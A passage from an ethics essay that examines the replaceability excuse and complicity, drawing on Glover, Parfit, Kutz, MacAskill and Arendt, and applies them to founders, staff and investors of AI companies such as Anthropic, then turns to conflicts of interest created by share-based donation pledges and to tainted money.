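Glover (1975) took the consequentialist side in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". He accepted that an act isn't wrong if it really makes no difference, but thought people claim this far too easily. *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of ethics course notes from Pomona College, explains one mistake that Glover called a size illusion. A donor who can't end a famine concludes that his gift won't matter to anyone, although it might save a life. Similarly, an AI researcher who raises the chance of human extinction by one in a million hardly changes the total risk, but with 8 billion people alive, the increase amounts to 8,000 expected deaths.

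Glover's best-known example concerns a hundred bandits who raid a village where a hundred people are about to eat lunch, each with a plate of a hundred baked beans. If every bandit takes one plate, each has obviously deprived someone of a meal. If every bandit instead takes one bean from each plate, no villager would notice what any one bandit took, but they would all still go hungry. Glover concluded that each bandit has still done one lunch's worth of harm.

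Other outcomes depend on a threshold, as in an election, where extra votes for a candidate who has already won change nothing. Investment can work either way. If a company needs $500 million and has offers of $1 billion, it may lose nothing when one investor withdraws. But if every extra offer lets it raise money a little more cheaply, each investor contributes slightly to any harm the company does.

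Glover also described spirals, in which a small act affects what others do next. A party that loses a few votes looks weaker and so loses more. By the same logic, an employee who resigns and is replaced the next day might still make it easier for the next person to resign.

In chapter 3 of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines two gunmen who shoot a man at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither gunman made him worse off, because he would have died anyway, but it would be absurd to say that nobody did anything wrong. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it makes no difference by itself. If five companies build systems that would each have led to the same disaster, each can truthfully say that the disaster would have happened without it, and all five may still have acted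 wrongly.

To avoid blaming bystanders, Parfit attributed a harm only to the smallest group whose members would have prevented it if they had all acted differently. A company's founders clearly belong to that group. Staff and investors are harder to place, because many different combinations of engineers or shareholders could stop a company by leaving, and none of them has to include any particular person. A company that really lowers the chance of disaster also differs from both gunmen, since neither of them reduced the victim's risk.

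Parfit thought replaceability sometimes matters. In another of his cases, four people can save a hundred trapped miners by standing on a platform that raises the lift. One of the four could instead save ten other people elsewhere, and a fifth person is ready to take the place of anyone who leaves. Parfit thought the one who could save the ten should leave. It therefore makes sense to ask who would replace you when you are choosing between good deeds, but his gunmen case shows that the same reasoning can fail as an excuse for harm.

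Christopher Kutz argued in *Complicity* (2000) that people are accountable for what a group does if they intentionally play a part in it, even if their own part makes no difference. He discussed the bombing of Dresden in February 1945, when Allied aircraft set off a firestorm that killed around 25,000 people. The city would still have burned if any one of the thousands of airmen had stayed at home. Kutz's principle covers an engineer who trains a dangerous model, however easily the company could replace her, and an investor who buys shares to get the company started. It hardly covers a teacher whose pension fund owns some of the shares. It applies most clearly to the founders, because they wrote the plan that everyone else joined.

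However, the airmen knew they were burning a city, whereas most AI staff are trying to make something useful and safe. Kutz's account helps us decide who shares the blame for a wrong, but we first have to show that building the technology is wrong.

In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin treat complicity, sharing responsibility for a wrong by contributing to it or joining in it, as a matter of degree. They consider how bad the wrong is, how freely and knowingly someone contributes, how much the contribution matters, and whether the contributor shares the wrongdoer's purpose. They also think complicity can be justified. After the Rwandan genocide of 1994, aid agencies in the refugee camps fed hundreds of thousands of people, including the killers who controlled the camps and were rearming. Some agencies left and others stayed, and Lepora and Goodin allow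 that an agency could be complicit and still right to stay.

This seems a fair way to think about a safety researcher at an AI company. Her work may make a reckless product easier to sell, but it may also prevent enough harm to justify it. "Complicity" is too weak a word for founders, since they run the project. An investor who funds the company at the start contributes more than someone who later buys shares from another shareholder, because the company gets no money from the later sale.

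### Taking a harmful job to do good

William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped to found effective altruism, gives the best-developed defence of the excuse. His *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013) describes a graduate, Sophie, who could work as a doctor for a charity on $50,000 a year, or earn $150,000 elsewhere and give away two-thirds. As a doctor she might save ten lives a week, but if the charity's next choice would have saved nine, hiring her saves only one more a week. If she takes the well-paid job instead, she displaces somebody who would have given away very little, so nearly all the good her donations do would not have happened otherwise.

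MacAskill then supposed that the well-paid job is at a petrochemical company. If Sophie refuses it, another engineer will produce the same emissions. If she takes it, her donations help some people and nobody is worse off. He argued that the people most threatened by climate change would all want her to take the job if they understood the facts. This is a strong reply to the charge that she is sacrificing some people for others. An AI founder could use it too, but only if the company adds no risk, because someone who was put in more danger and got nothing in return would ask the founder to stop.

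Taking a harmful job can change who suffers. A wheat speculator, for example, may hurt different poor people than her replacement would have. MacAskill thought the job could still be justified if the harm is an unintended side effect and the donations do far more good. He compared it to bombing an arms factory to end a war early, knowing that some civilians will die.

MacAskill's main real-life example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the profits to save about 1,200 Jews. Hardly anyone thinks Schindler should have refused to run them. But he deliberately ran them badly, so the German army got less from them than it would have under another owner. A leading AI company can't do this, because it has to build excellent models to stay ahead. Talented employees face the same problem. The charity doctor saves one more life a week than her replacement would because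 she is better at the job, but being better at a harmful job may mean doing more harm.

MacAskill was willing to accept Williams's verdict on George, but he thought many graduates have no deep objection to the harmful career and others object because of a mistake. An environmentalist may hate oil companies because they damage the climate, without noticing that an oil salary could pay for protecting it. Friedrich Engels disliked working for a capitalist firm but did it to support Karl Marx, which MacAskill thought showed more integrity than refusing. He admitted that well-paid colleagues might corrupt an idealist, and suggested publicly announcing the plan to donate or signing a legally binding deed. Anthropic's founders have announced a plan to donate but have not bound themselves to it.

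A blog post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre, which works on practical ethics, quotes a critic called Allen, who says he spent more than three decades on Wall Street. Asked how much everyone in the mortgage securitisation industry would have to give away to undo the harm they caused, he answers, "More than they have ever made." Each trader could reply that someone else would have done the same, but that doesn't excuse what the traders did together, as Parfit's gunmen show.

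Replacement can also involve more than two people. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, pointed out that the person who takes your place leaves another job, which somebody else then fills, and so on. If an engineer turns down an AI company, the company may hire her replacement away from a university or a safety charity. Her refusal could then do harm, though the chain of replacements might end with somebody who was doing nothing useful.

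Benjamin Todd and MacAskill founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, which has since become more cautious. In 2015, its *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* said that people who suit a job well are probably not easy to replace. Its fuller guidance, *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job*, says that taking a seriously harmful job for the greater good is a mistake "in the vast majority of cases". Such a job may violate people's rights, and it may damage the worker's character and the reputation of any movement she belongs to. She has probably overestimated the good she will do, especially if she stands to gain money or status, and there is often a harmless job that is nearly as good.

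80,000 Hours roughly estimates that many people would allow a seriously wrongful harm if the benefits were 100 times as large, though the figure might be anywhere from 10 to 1,000, depending on their moral views. If the harm is only a side effect, benefits two to five times as large might be enough. In one of its examples, a finance worker earns $200,000 and gives $50,000 a year to a malaria charity, which saves about seven lives. 80,000 Hours values this at over 50 times the harm an average finance job does.

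An AI founder whose company adds to the risk would find these ratios hard to meet. Even if the Anthropic founders' pledge saved 22.4 million lives, the benefit would be at least 100 times the harm only if the company added no more than 224,000 expected deaths, which is equivalent to raising the chance of extinction by 0.0028 percentage points. At a ratio of five, the limit is 0.056 percentage points.

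The guidance also lists jobs that are probably too harmful to take, even for someone who donates. The list includes weapons development, so the guidance would advise George to refuse. It covers work at leading AI companies separately.

The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 is the best-known disaster to come from this way of thinking. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had gone into finance to give his earnings away, partly on MacAskill's advice, and a jury later convicted him of defrauding customers. 80,000 Hours was already urging caution about harmful jobs in June 2017, when it first published its article on them. The clearest change to the article since the collapse is a warning against committing fraud or stealing in order to donate, which mentions the charges against Bankman-Fried. The collapse also made the article's general points about reputation and overconfidence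 much harder to dismiss. It doesn't refute the argument about Sophie, because nobody else was about to take those customers' money. But it shows the danger of assuming that an idealist will do no more harm in a job than whoever would have replaced him.

### Arms dealers, hired killers and harsh officials

In September 2014, police in Hong Kong fired British-made tear gas at peaceful protesters. Philip Hammond, then Britain's foreign secretary, called the gas's origin "a rather immaterial point", since the police could have bought it from the United States. In *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, Christensen calls this the inconsequence argument and notes that people also used it to defend selling arms to South Africa under apartheid.

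Christensen notes that the argument can fail because an additional seller may push down the price, so that the regime buys more weapons. He also imagines an official who approves a sale without checking whether anyone else would supply the arms. Even if others would have, the official acted wrongly, because he was careless with other people's lives. So a founder who wants to rely on the excuse needs good evidence for it before starting the company, and can't just point out afterwards that rivals exist.

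The philosopher Victor Tadros changed Jim's story to test the excuse on its own. In his version, which Christensen retells, the soldier will kill one villager if Jim doesn't. If Jim does, he gets some jellybeans that would otherwise go to waste. The villager is no worse off, but Tadros thinks Jim would surely be wrong to kill him. If that is right, the excuse can't justify joining in merely for profit.

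The excuse isn't worthless, though. Christensen observes that many people who would let Jim shoot one villager to save nineteen would forbid him to shoot someone from a neighbouring village, whom the soldier never meant to kill. It must therefore matter to them that the villager would have died anyway. A builder that gives its profits away is somewhere between the two versions of the story, since it receives a reward, like the jellybeans, but uses it to save lives. The excuse is easier to make about extinction than about lesser harms, because extinction would kill the same people whichever company caused it, while two companies' products might help different criminals hurt different victims.

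The hired killer is a harder case. Suppose a gang offers a man $100,000 to kill a shopkeeper, and a rival will do it if he declines. He plans to spend the fee on malaria nets, which would save about twenty people. If only the difference he makes counts, he should accept. MacAskill refuses to defend this. He says a morally sensitive person could hardly bring himself to do the job, and that taking it would disgrace the idea of earning money to give away. Those reasons seem too weak, since most people would condemn the killer even if he were calm and nobody found out. A better explanation is that he intends the shopkeeper's death. Christensen notes that arms exporters often don't intend anybody's death, because they have made their profit even if the weapons are destroyed soon after delivery. AI founders don't intend a disaster either, and would lose everything in one. That distinguishes them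 from the killer, though recklessness can also be seriously wrong.

The harsh official has the best excuse. A prison governor might permit some beatings, knowing that his likely successor would permit far more, and the prisoners would probably beg him to stay. His case is also the closest to Anthropic's argument for taking part in AI development. Philosophy Talk's *Harmful Jobs, Net Impact* gives a milder example, in which a law graduate could join the US Environmental Protection Agency under a head whose policies she opposes and try to soften them.

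Hannah Arendt distrusted this kind of reasoning. In "Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship" (1964), she discussed Germans who had kept their posts under the Nazis and later said they had stayed to prevent something worse. She replied that people who choose the lesser evil soon forget that they have chosen an evil. The regime had used this to get officials used to small crimes before asking them to accept larger ones. She also rejected the plea that an official was only a replaceable cog, because a court can still ask why he became one and why he remained one. She thought the people who refused to take part had asked themselves whether they could live with themselves afterwards.

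Arendt's point about forgetting could apply to anyone who stays in order to moderate something dangerous, even though AI companies aren't murderous dictatorships and their staff can resign without risking their lives. Founders are most at risk because they can change their own limits. In 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. A follower of Arendt could have seen a company getting used to what it once refused to do, while Anthropic said its competitors had changed the situation. Employees might guard against this by writing down, before they start, what would make them leave. Investors can hardly claim to be moderating anything unless they use their votes or their influence on the company.

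### If everyone used the excuse

Suppose an AI company needs a hundred engineers and a thousand are qualified. Each correctly believes that if she refuses, someone else will accept. If they all act on this belief, the company fills every post, but if all thousand refused, it couldn't fill any. On one view, a person should therefore ask what would happen if everyone in her position acted on the excuse, and not only what difference she makes.

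Glover wasn't persuaded by the question "What if everyone did it?", because it is unclear how to describe what everyone is doing. The result may be terrible if every company builds dangerous AI, but quite good if companies build it only when they are more careful than their rivals. But each company has to judge for itself whether it is more careful, and most can persuade themselves that they are, so in practice nearly everyone builds.

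Jaan Tallinn, the early Anthropic investor who spends his proceeds on AI safety, has debated this with critics online. He conceded that it was fair to criticise his investment by asking what policy people like him should follow. He was borrowing loosely from functional decision theory, which says roughly that you should choose as if you were also choosing for everyone who reasons as you do. He still defended the investment, arguing that well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money and that Anthropic would otherwise have taken it from venture capitalists. He couldn't see that the world would obviously be better if he had declined.

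One critic replied that the founders would have had a harder time if Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz and others worried about AI had all refused to invest. Tallinn disagreed that money would have been harder to raise, but thought investors known for their interest in safety might have helped Anthropic attract its first staff. The critic also suggested that an investor with doubts about a company could publish them before investing, so that people considering a job there would know what to watch for.

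Wei Dai, a computer engineer who had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic, doubted the argument from policy. He suspected that human choices are hardly linked in the way the theory requires, because people differ in their attitude to risk, their moral beliefs and their trust in others. The group whose decisions are linked to yours might contain little more than copies of you in other possible universes. Another participant argued that even if you cooperate because of the theory, people who don't believe in it will carry on as before.

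Dai seems right that one investor's private refusal doesn't make a stranger refuse. But people also influence each other in ordinary ways, by setting an example, starting a campaign or agreeing to act together. Tallinn noted that his approach resembled Moskovitz's, so a few like-minded funders may have had more power together than any had alone. Dai declined for reasons that didn't depend on decision theory. He didn't want to signal approval of Anthropic's plans or help with something he thought increased the risk, and he worried that owning shares would bias him.

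### Leaving and staying

Jacob Coxon, who had worked on how to train AI models, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and criticized its race with OpenAI in a public post. "Neither company is acting responsibly", he wrote. According to *Anthropic researcher resigns* (Nolan, 2026), he thought OpenAI's staff had not really taken in what was at stake. He wrote that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were racing to be first because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

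The older chemist appeals to that belief in his argument to George. Coxon asked other researchers whether they should put their heads down "because ‘it's happening anyway’" or call for different conditions, so he was trying to influence them as well as avoid complicity himself. If a public resignation persuades others to leave or to demand changes, even a strict consequentialist has to count those effects, which a quiet resignation wouldn't have.

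Two senior colleagues who had not resigned agreed publicly with much of what he said. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he puts the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10%, and that the company doesn't yet have a plan for making superintelligent systems safe. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more worried. He said the companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Commercial pressure explains their conduct without excusing it, but the fear of competitors could excuse it if that fear is justified.

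Employees who stay can also say that they have influence inside the company. More than 1,300 people at the leading laboratories signed the July letter calling for tools to slow down automated AI development, and their signatures probably carried more weight because they worked there. Being replaceable can even be a reason for a safety researcher to stay, if the replacement would care less about the danger. It is a weaker reason for somebody whose job is to make models more capable, as Coxon's was, because a less skilled replacement might slow the work down.

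Some people in that kind of job have thought about this and stayed. One Anthropic employee who works on making models more capable wrote in an online discussion that the work probably reduces the risk of extinction overall, but that there is around a 25% chance it is a horrible and immensely harmful mistake. Someone who reasons only from expected consequences could accept those odds if the likely benefit is large enough, but William Saunders could not, because he demands overwhelming evidence of benefit.

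## How a financial stake can bias the giver

Anthropic pays its staff partly in shares, so an employee who estimates the chance that her work is a terrible mistake has a financial interest in the answer. The founders have a far larger interest, and the first two premises of the builder's argument rest largely on their judgement. If owning the shares distorts that judgement, the argument could seem sound to the people who make it and still be wrong.

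The usual definition of a conflict of interest comes from *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (Thompson, 1993), an article for doctors. Someone has a conflict of interest when a secondary interest, such as money, tends to have too much influence on their professional judgement about a primary one, such as a patient's welfare. The definition describes a person's situation rather than their conduct, so a surgeon who owns shares in a maker of artificial hips has a conflict of interest even if she always chooses the best hip for the patient.

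AI founders' conflict of interest gives other people a reason to check their judgement, because outsiders can't see whether money has affected it, and the founders may not know either. Pointing out the conflict doesn't accuse them of misconduct. The Hastings Center, which studies medical ethics, points out that a conflict can damage public trust even without evidence that anyone's work has suffered. Spevick (2003), in *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research*, suggests that researchers may therefore have to refuse some otherwise acceptable ties with industry.

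### What the stake could distort

For an AI builder, the primary interest is the safety of everyone the technology might harm. A founder has to judge how dangerous a new model is and whether to stop work on it. She also decides which laws to support and, once she starts giving, which organisations to fund. In each case, one answer may be worth billions of dollars more to her than another.

Critics have been most specific about the grants. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's safety policy. He has argued for approaches that get companies to reduce risk without slowing them down, and Transformer reports that critics see this as motivated reasoning, or reasoning towards a conclusion one already wants. There is a good case for his view, since companies adopt cheap precautions more readily than expensive ones. But it is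 also the view that would suit a shareholder best, and an outsider can't easily tell whether the argument or the financial interest explains why he holds it.

Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group because the funder serves Anthropic's interests. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, thinks groups like hers are unlikely to get much of the money that Anthropic's staff give away. A refusal is weak evidence of bias, because a funder may think a campaign for a pause won't work. It will be easier to test for bias once Anthropic's staff have given away enough to compare the groups they support with the ones they turn down.

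### Why a promise to give leaves the conflict in place

The founders' financial stake can bias them even though they are giving most of the money away, because a donor who wants to do good still wants a larger fund.

Suppose legislators are considering a rule that would make AI safer and cut Anthropic's share price by a tenth. The founders' $112 billion pledge would shrink by about $11 billion. At $5,000 a life, the optimistic estimate used earlier, the charities they support would save about 2.2 million fewer people. Even a founder with no interest in luxury could find that very painful if they care a great deal about malaria.

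The founder could still reach the right answer. With 8 billion people alive, a rule that lowers the chance of everyone dying by 0.028 percentage points saves about 2.2 million expected lives, so an impartial donor should support any rule that lowers it by more than that. But nobody can measure a change that small. A founder who hopes the reduction is 0.01 points can find reasons to believe it, while someone without shares might guess 0.1 for the same rule. Her good intentions may even make the bias harder to notice, since she would be ashamed to bend her judgement to buy a yacht but might not recognise that she was doing it to fund bed nets.

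The pledge reduces the selfish part of the conflict. Each founder's stake was worth about $20 billion at the offer price, so without a pledge, a 10% fall in its value would cost each of them $2 billion. If they keep only a fifth of their stakes, the same fall would cost each of them $400 million. Someone left with $3.6 billion might hardly notice that loss in daily life.

Interests other than money may matter more by then. The founders run one of the most valuable companies in the world, and governments ask for their opinion. They have also spent years telling recruits that Anthropic makes the world safer, so it would be painful for them to conclude that it doesn't. Pledging their money doesn't change this. Sam Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that he owned no equity in OpenAI, yet OpenAI raced as hard as its competitors, though he may have had good reasons for that.

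Owning shares can also encourage caution. An accident that customers blamed on Anthropic would hurt the share price, so shareholders have a reason to prevent it. This incentive is weaker for harms that nobody can trace to the company. It is also too weak to match the harm of extinction, because a shareholder can't lose more than everything she owns, however many other people die.

### How stakes change beliefs

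The best evidence that a stake changes what people sincerely believe comes from mock lawsuits. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews experiments in which pairs of people read the same papers about a road accident. One played the plaintiff, who was suing for $100,000, and the other played the defendant. Before trying to settle, each guessed how much a judge had awarded after reading the same papers. The researchers rewarded accurate guesses, so nobody gained by deceiving themselves. Even so, the plaintiffs' guesses averaged almost twice the defendants'.

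When people learned which side they were on before reading the papers, 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% when they learned it afterwards. Those who already knew their side seem to have given more weight to the evidence that favoured it.

Several of Anthropic's founders were worried about AI before they owned any shares in the company, so the shares can't explain why they think AI is dangerous. But they had the shares when they judged whether their competitors were careless, whether a particular model was safe enough to release, and whether to drop the promise to pause. The shares could have biased those judgements, which premises 1 and 2 depend on.

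In *Creating Convergence* (1997), Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff tested a way to reduce self-serving bias. They had 49 pairs of business students negotiate the same lawsuit, and charged each side $5,000 in pretend legal fees for every five minutes without a settlement. In 23 of the pairs, both students first listed the weaknesses in their own case. Only one of those pairs failed to settle, compared with nine of the other 26. The average gap between the two sides' predictions of the judge's award was also smaller in those pairs, about $4,700 compared with $21,800 in the others. In earlier experiments, telling people about the bias had made no difference. They expected their opponent to be biased but thought they were immune.

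These are small groups of students, but professionals seem to show the same bias. Babcock and Loewenstein also report a field study of pay talks between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, which found self-serving judgements of what was fair. Babcock and colleagues cite similar evidence about experienced trial lawyers. They doubt that experience removes the bias, because a lawyer who keeps losing can blame the judges.

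AI founders may find it even harder than the students did to correct themselves. The students could eventually learn that the judge had awarded $30,560, but no one will ever announce the true chance of an AI catastrophe. But the students had only half an hour in their roles, while founders have years to reconsider and many critics to point out their mistakes. Founders would also die in the worst disasters, which gives them a reason to estimate the risk accurately. The experiments give good reason to suspect that a founder's estimates lean in her favour, but they can't be used to measure by how much.

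### When everyone knows about the stake

Anthropic's prospectus lists its founders' shares, and anyone can look up the price. Disclosing the stake may solve much of the problem, because listeners can make allowances for a speaker's interest.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that disclosing a conflict of interest can make things worse. In their experiment, some students estimated the value of jars of coins after seeing each jar for about ten seconds from a few feet away. Others were advisers, who could examine the jar closely and suggest a figure. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate, but others earned more when the estimator guessed too high.

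Cain's doctoral dissertation gives the full results for the 147 students. The jars held $18.16 on average. Advisers with no conflict of interest suggested $16.48, those with a hidden conflict suggested $20.16, and those with a disclosed conflict suggested $24.16. The estimators trusted the last group less, but not enough to offset the higher suggestions, and their average error was $6.69, compared with $5.14 when the conflict was hidden.

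Cain and his colleagues offer two explanations. An adviser who expects people to discount her advice may exaggerate to make up for it. She may also feel that, having warned them, she has done her duty and can fairly mislead them.

The advisers mostly knew they were exaggerating. When the researchers paid them for their own honest estimates, the three groups' answers ranged from $15.62 to $16.95, and the differences weren't statistically significant. So the coin jars, unlike the lawsuits, show how a stake affects what people say rather than what they believe. Exaggerating to a stranger about a coin jar is also much easier than misleading investors in a prospectus, where a false statement can lead to a lawsuit.

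The second explanation is the more worrying one for AI. Founders have told the public that they own billions of dollars in shares and that their product might kill everyone. They may come to feel that people who keep using the product after hearing the warning have accepted the risk. There is no direct evidence that any founder thinks this way, and it would be perverse to conclude that founders should have kept quiet.

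### Whether giving makes people behave worse

Feeling that one has done one's duty can lead to moral licensing, the tendency to behave worse after doing or planning something good. If the effect is strong, a large pledge could make a founder less careful at work.

*When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires* (List and Momeni, 2021) reports the experiment closest to this concern. List and Momeni set up a real firm and hired more than 1,500 workers, for some of whom the firm also gave to charity. The giving increased the number of workers who cheated the firm by shirking their main duties by 24%, even though the employer, not the workers, gave. If the same thing happened at an AI company, the staff who test models might become less thorough because the company is generous. But shirking in a temporary job is much less serious than neglecting a safety test that might protect one's own family.

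The wider research on moral licensing has not held up well. In 2015, Blanken and colleagues combined 91 studies and found an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations. With an effect that size, a randomly chosen person who had just done something good would behave worse than one who hadn't about 59 times in 100. But journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, which inflates the average. Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, used two methods to correct for this in a later, larger collection of studies. One reduced the effect to 0.18 and the other to roughly zero. They think the first figure may be too high and the second too low. Among the large attempts to repeat the original findings, two found no effect and one, with more than 3,000 people, found an effect of 0.15.

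*Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) notes that people in these experiments sometimes balance a good act with a bad one and sometimes keep behaving well. Being watched also seems to matter. *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (2025), another meta-analysis, predicted larger licensing effects among people whom others could observe. If that is right, making a pledge public would increase the risk of licensing, though none of these studies involved a promise to give away billions over many years.

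Moral licensing is therefore a weak reason to distrust the founders. The lawsuits are a better reason, because the bias in them doesn't depend on giving.

### Investors who give the proceeds away

Jaan Tallinn invests in AI and spends the proceeds on safety. Grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which he largely finances, rose from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024, and he says about half of his giving goes through other channels. His ability to pay for safety work therefore rises with the value of the companies that may make it necessary. This is a sensible way to have money when it is most useful, but it gives him a charitable reason, as well as a selfish one, to hope those companies do well.

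Tallinn has noticed that money can affect what his fellow investors believe. He thinks venture capitalists tend to dismiss the risks of AI mainly because they are used to assuming that startups do good. He adds that an investor who admits doubts that they do will find it harder to raise funds.

Investing in a company may also discourage people from criticising it. One critic argued in an online debate that startups expect their investors not to criticise them, and that an investor who calls a company harmful will at least lose the chance to invest again. The critic also expected the company's supporters to put social pressure on an influential investor. Another participant disagreed, saying that people can invest in a company and still publicly state that they don't endorse it.

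Tallinn's own behaviour supports the second view. He invested in Anthropic in 2021, and in 2023 he signed the open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. But he was already rich from Skype, so he could risk antagonising a company he had invested in. A first-time investor with most of her savings in Anthropic would find that harder, and nobody can count the criticisms that investors decided not to make.

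Wei Dai refused to invest in the company, partly to keep his judgement free of bias, and his case shows how much money such independence can cost. He says the company was worth about $1 billion when it approached him. It went public at 1,500 times that value, although later share issues would have diluted his stake. As he remembers it, small investors like him would have had no votes, so the shares might have biased him without giving him any influence over the company.

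Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna did invest, but last year they transferred their Anthropic stake to a nonprofit so that they wouldn't profit personally, according to a spokesperson's statement reported by KSL. This removes the selfish part of the conflict more thoroughly than the founders' pledge does, because they have given up the shares. If the nonprofit still holds them, the charitable part remains, because its grants will depend on Anthropic's success. The couple haven't named the nonprofit, so outsiders can't check whether it has sold the shares or who decides how to spend the money.

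### What builders can say in reply

Insiders often know the risks best because they have used models the public hasn't seen and read unpublished test results. If everyone with shares in an AI company kept quiet about AI, the public would never have heard Evan Hubinger's warning. This is a good reason to listen to insiders, but not to let them make the final decision. Courts hear expert witnesses paid by one side, but a judge or jury with no stake in the case decides it.

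Critics of AI companies can have conflicts of interest too. A campaigner whose salary and reputation depend on AI being dangerous may find it hard to accept evidence that it is safe. In the mock lawsuits, both sides were biased towards their own interests. But no campaigner has $20 billion at stake, and campaigners don't decide whether to release a model.

Builders can also point to their support for rules that would cost them money. Transformer reports that Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs political candidates who favour AI safety regulation. This is some evidence that the company isn't simply defending its profits. But the gift was only about 0.005% of the company's value at the time, and a rule that binds every company may hurt a careful one less than its rivals. Dario Amodei also supports restricting sales of advanced chips to China, which would directly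 hold back some of Anthropic's competitors.

A builder's support for a rule would be more persuasive if the rule hurt the builder more than its rivals. Amodei's proposed limits on how fast AI systems may improve themselves come closer to meeting that standard, since Anthropic says it needs AI to speed up its research to keep up. But a limit on everyone would still help the leading company stay ahead.

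Finally, someone who profits from believing that a unilateral pause is useless may still be right. When people can check an argument themselves, as they can with the mathematics of an AI race, they don't need to know what its author owns. But they can't check an insider's impression that her company is more careful than its competitors, or that a secret model is safe enough to release. They have to rely partly on her judgement for such claims, so it is reasonable to ask what might have distorted it.

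### What a giver could do about it

Selling the shares early is the most direct remedy. Once a donor has sold her shares and put the money into something unrelated to AI, a rule that lowers Anthropic's share price costs her charities nothing. If the founders sold half of the shares they have pledged, a 10% fall in the share price would cost their causes about $5.6 billion instead of $11.2 billion. They could set a timetable in advance so that they couldn't time their sales around safety decisions.

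But if the shares doubled after an early sale, the charities would get half of what they could have had. Donors who expect AI to advance quickly, as Tallinn does, would also be giving up money in the situation where they think safety work most needs it. And selling wouldn't affect the founders' status or their control of the company, which they could keep without the pledged shares.

A donor can instead give up control of the grants. She could transfer the money irrevocably to a foundation whose board she can't appoint or dismiss, and let the board decide whether to support groups that want to shut her company down. This would keep her bias out of the choice of grants and protect recipients from having to please her. It does little to reduce bias in her other judgements if the foundation holds shares in her company, because she will probably still want it to have more to spend. A donor-advised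 fund gives up less control, because the donor still recommends the grants. Anthropic's own fund gives up even less, because the company owns it.

Recusal means stepping out of a decision in which one has an interest. This is easy for a founder who sits on a grants committee, but very hard for one whose job is to decide when to release a model. The company could give that decision to people without shares. Anthropic has taken a step in this direction with its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect most of the company's board and are meant to have no financial interest in the company. But this step is only partial if thezvi is right that founders and employees acting together can overrule the trust.

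Disclosure is the easiest remedy, and Loewenstein, Sah and Cain still support it after finding that it has side effects. In *The Unintended Consequences of Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, they call it "almost certainly a good thing" for patients to know about their doctors' financial interests. They recommend that patients also get a second opinion from a doctor without a conflict, and have time to think before deciding. The equivalent for AI would be for independent experts to examine the same model and publish their conclusions before its release.

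Having to disclose conflicts of interest can also lead advisers to avoid them, as Sah and Loewenstein found in *Nothing to Declare*. Disclosure laws for doctors have had mixed results, according to *Keeping a Clean Reputation*. A Massachusetts law reduced prescriptions of several kinds of drug, but a federal law hardly changed the average payment from drug companies and concentrated larger payments on fewer doctors. AI founders can't easily avoid their conflict this way, because they already own the shares and their ownership is already public knowledge.

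The mock lawsuits suggest that founders could guard against bias without selling their shares. Before each major release, they could write down the strongest case for holding the model back and publish as much of it as is safe. They could also decide which test results would make them stop, and do so before they know how the model performs or how much money it might earn. Anthropic's promise to pause was an attempt at this, but the company was able to withdraw it. Such a commitment would protect better against bias if changing it required the agreement of people who own no shares.

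## Whether charities and watchdogs should take the money

If a founder who doubts her own impartiality pays a watchdog to check her company's work, the watchdog has a stake too, because its budget depends on people who own the company. Charities unrelated to AI also have to decide whether to accept money from a technology its makers call dangerous.

People call money tainted when they think its source gives a recipient a moral reason to refuse it. They usually have one of four reasons in mind: the recipient would share in the wrong, improve the giver's reputation, lose its independence, or lose the public's trust.

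The clearest case of sharing in a donor's wrong is accepting stolen money, which a church should return to its owner. AI profits come from willing customers, so there is no such owner, and a charity that accepts a gift afterwards did nothing to create the risk. The charity comes closer to taking part if it keeps donated shares and profits from every new sale, or if the company relies on the goodwill its gifts earn.

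Accepting a gift can also improve the donor's reputation. For decades, museums displayed the name of the Sackler family, some of whom owned the company that made the addictive painkiller OxyContin, and visitors had no reason to think badly of them. In 2019, after MIT had secretly taken money from the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, the law professor Lawrence Lessig argued that an institution that accepts such gifts should at least keep them anonymous, so that the giver gets no credit. He still thought MIT had been wrong to take Epstein's money. Anonymity would be a bad solution for a watchdog, because nobody could check whether it was going easy on a donor it refused to name.

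A watchdog loses its independence if the money changes what it does or says. Even if the money changes nothing, the watchdog can lose the public's trust, because outsiders can't know its staff's motives.

The usual argument for accepting the money is that it does more good with a charity than with the donor. If a malaria charity turns down $10 million and the donor buys a yacht, about 2,000 people die whom the charity could have saved at $5,000 a life. Their families might reasonably ask what the charity gained by refusing. But a refusal may only send the money to another charity. This is the case with donor-advised funds, which some of the Anthropic staff are using, because money in them has to go to some charity. The loss is then the difference between what the two charities would achieve.

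### Rockefeller and the missionaries

The best-known dispute about tainted money began in 1905, when the American Board of Commissioners for Foreign Missions, a Congregational body, accepted $100,000 (more than $3 million in today's money) from John D. Rockefeller. A group of Congregational ministers protested, and Washington Gladden, then moderator of the denomination's national council, took up their cause.

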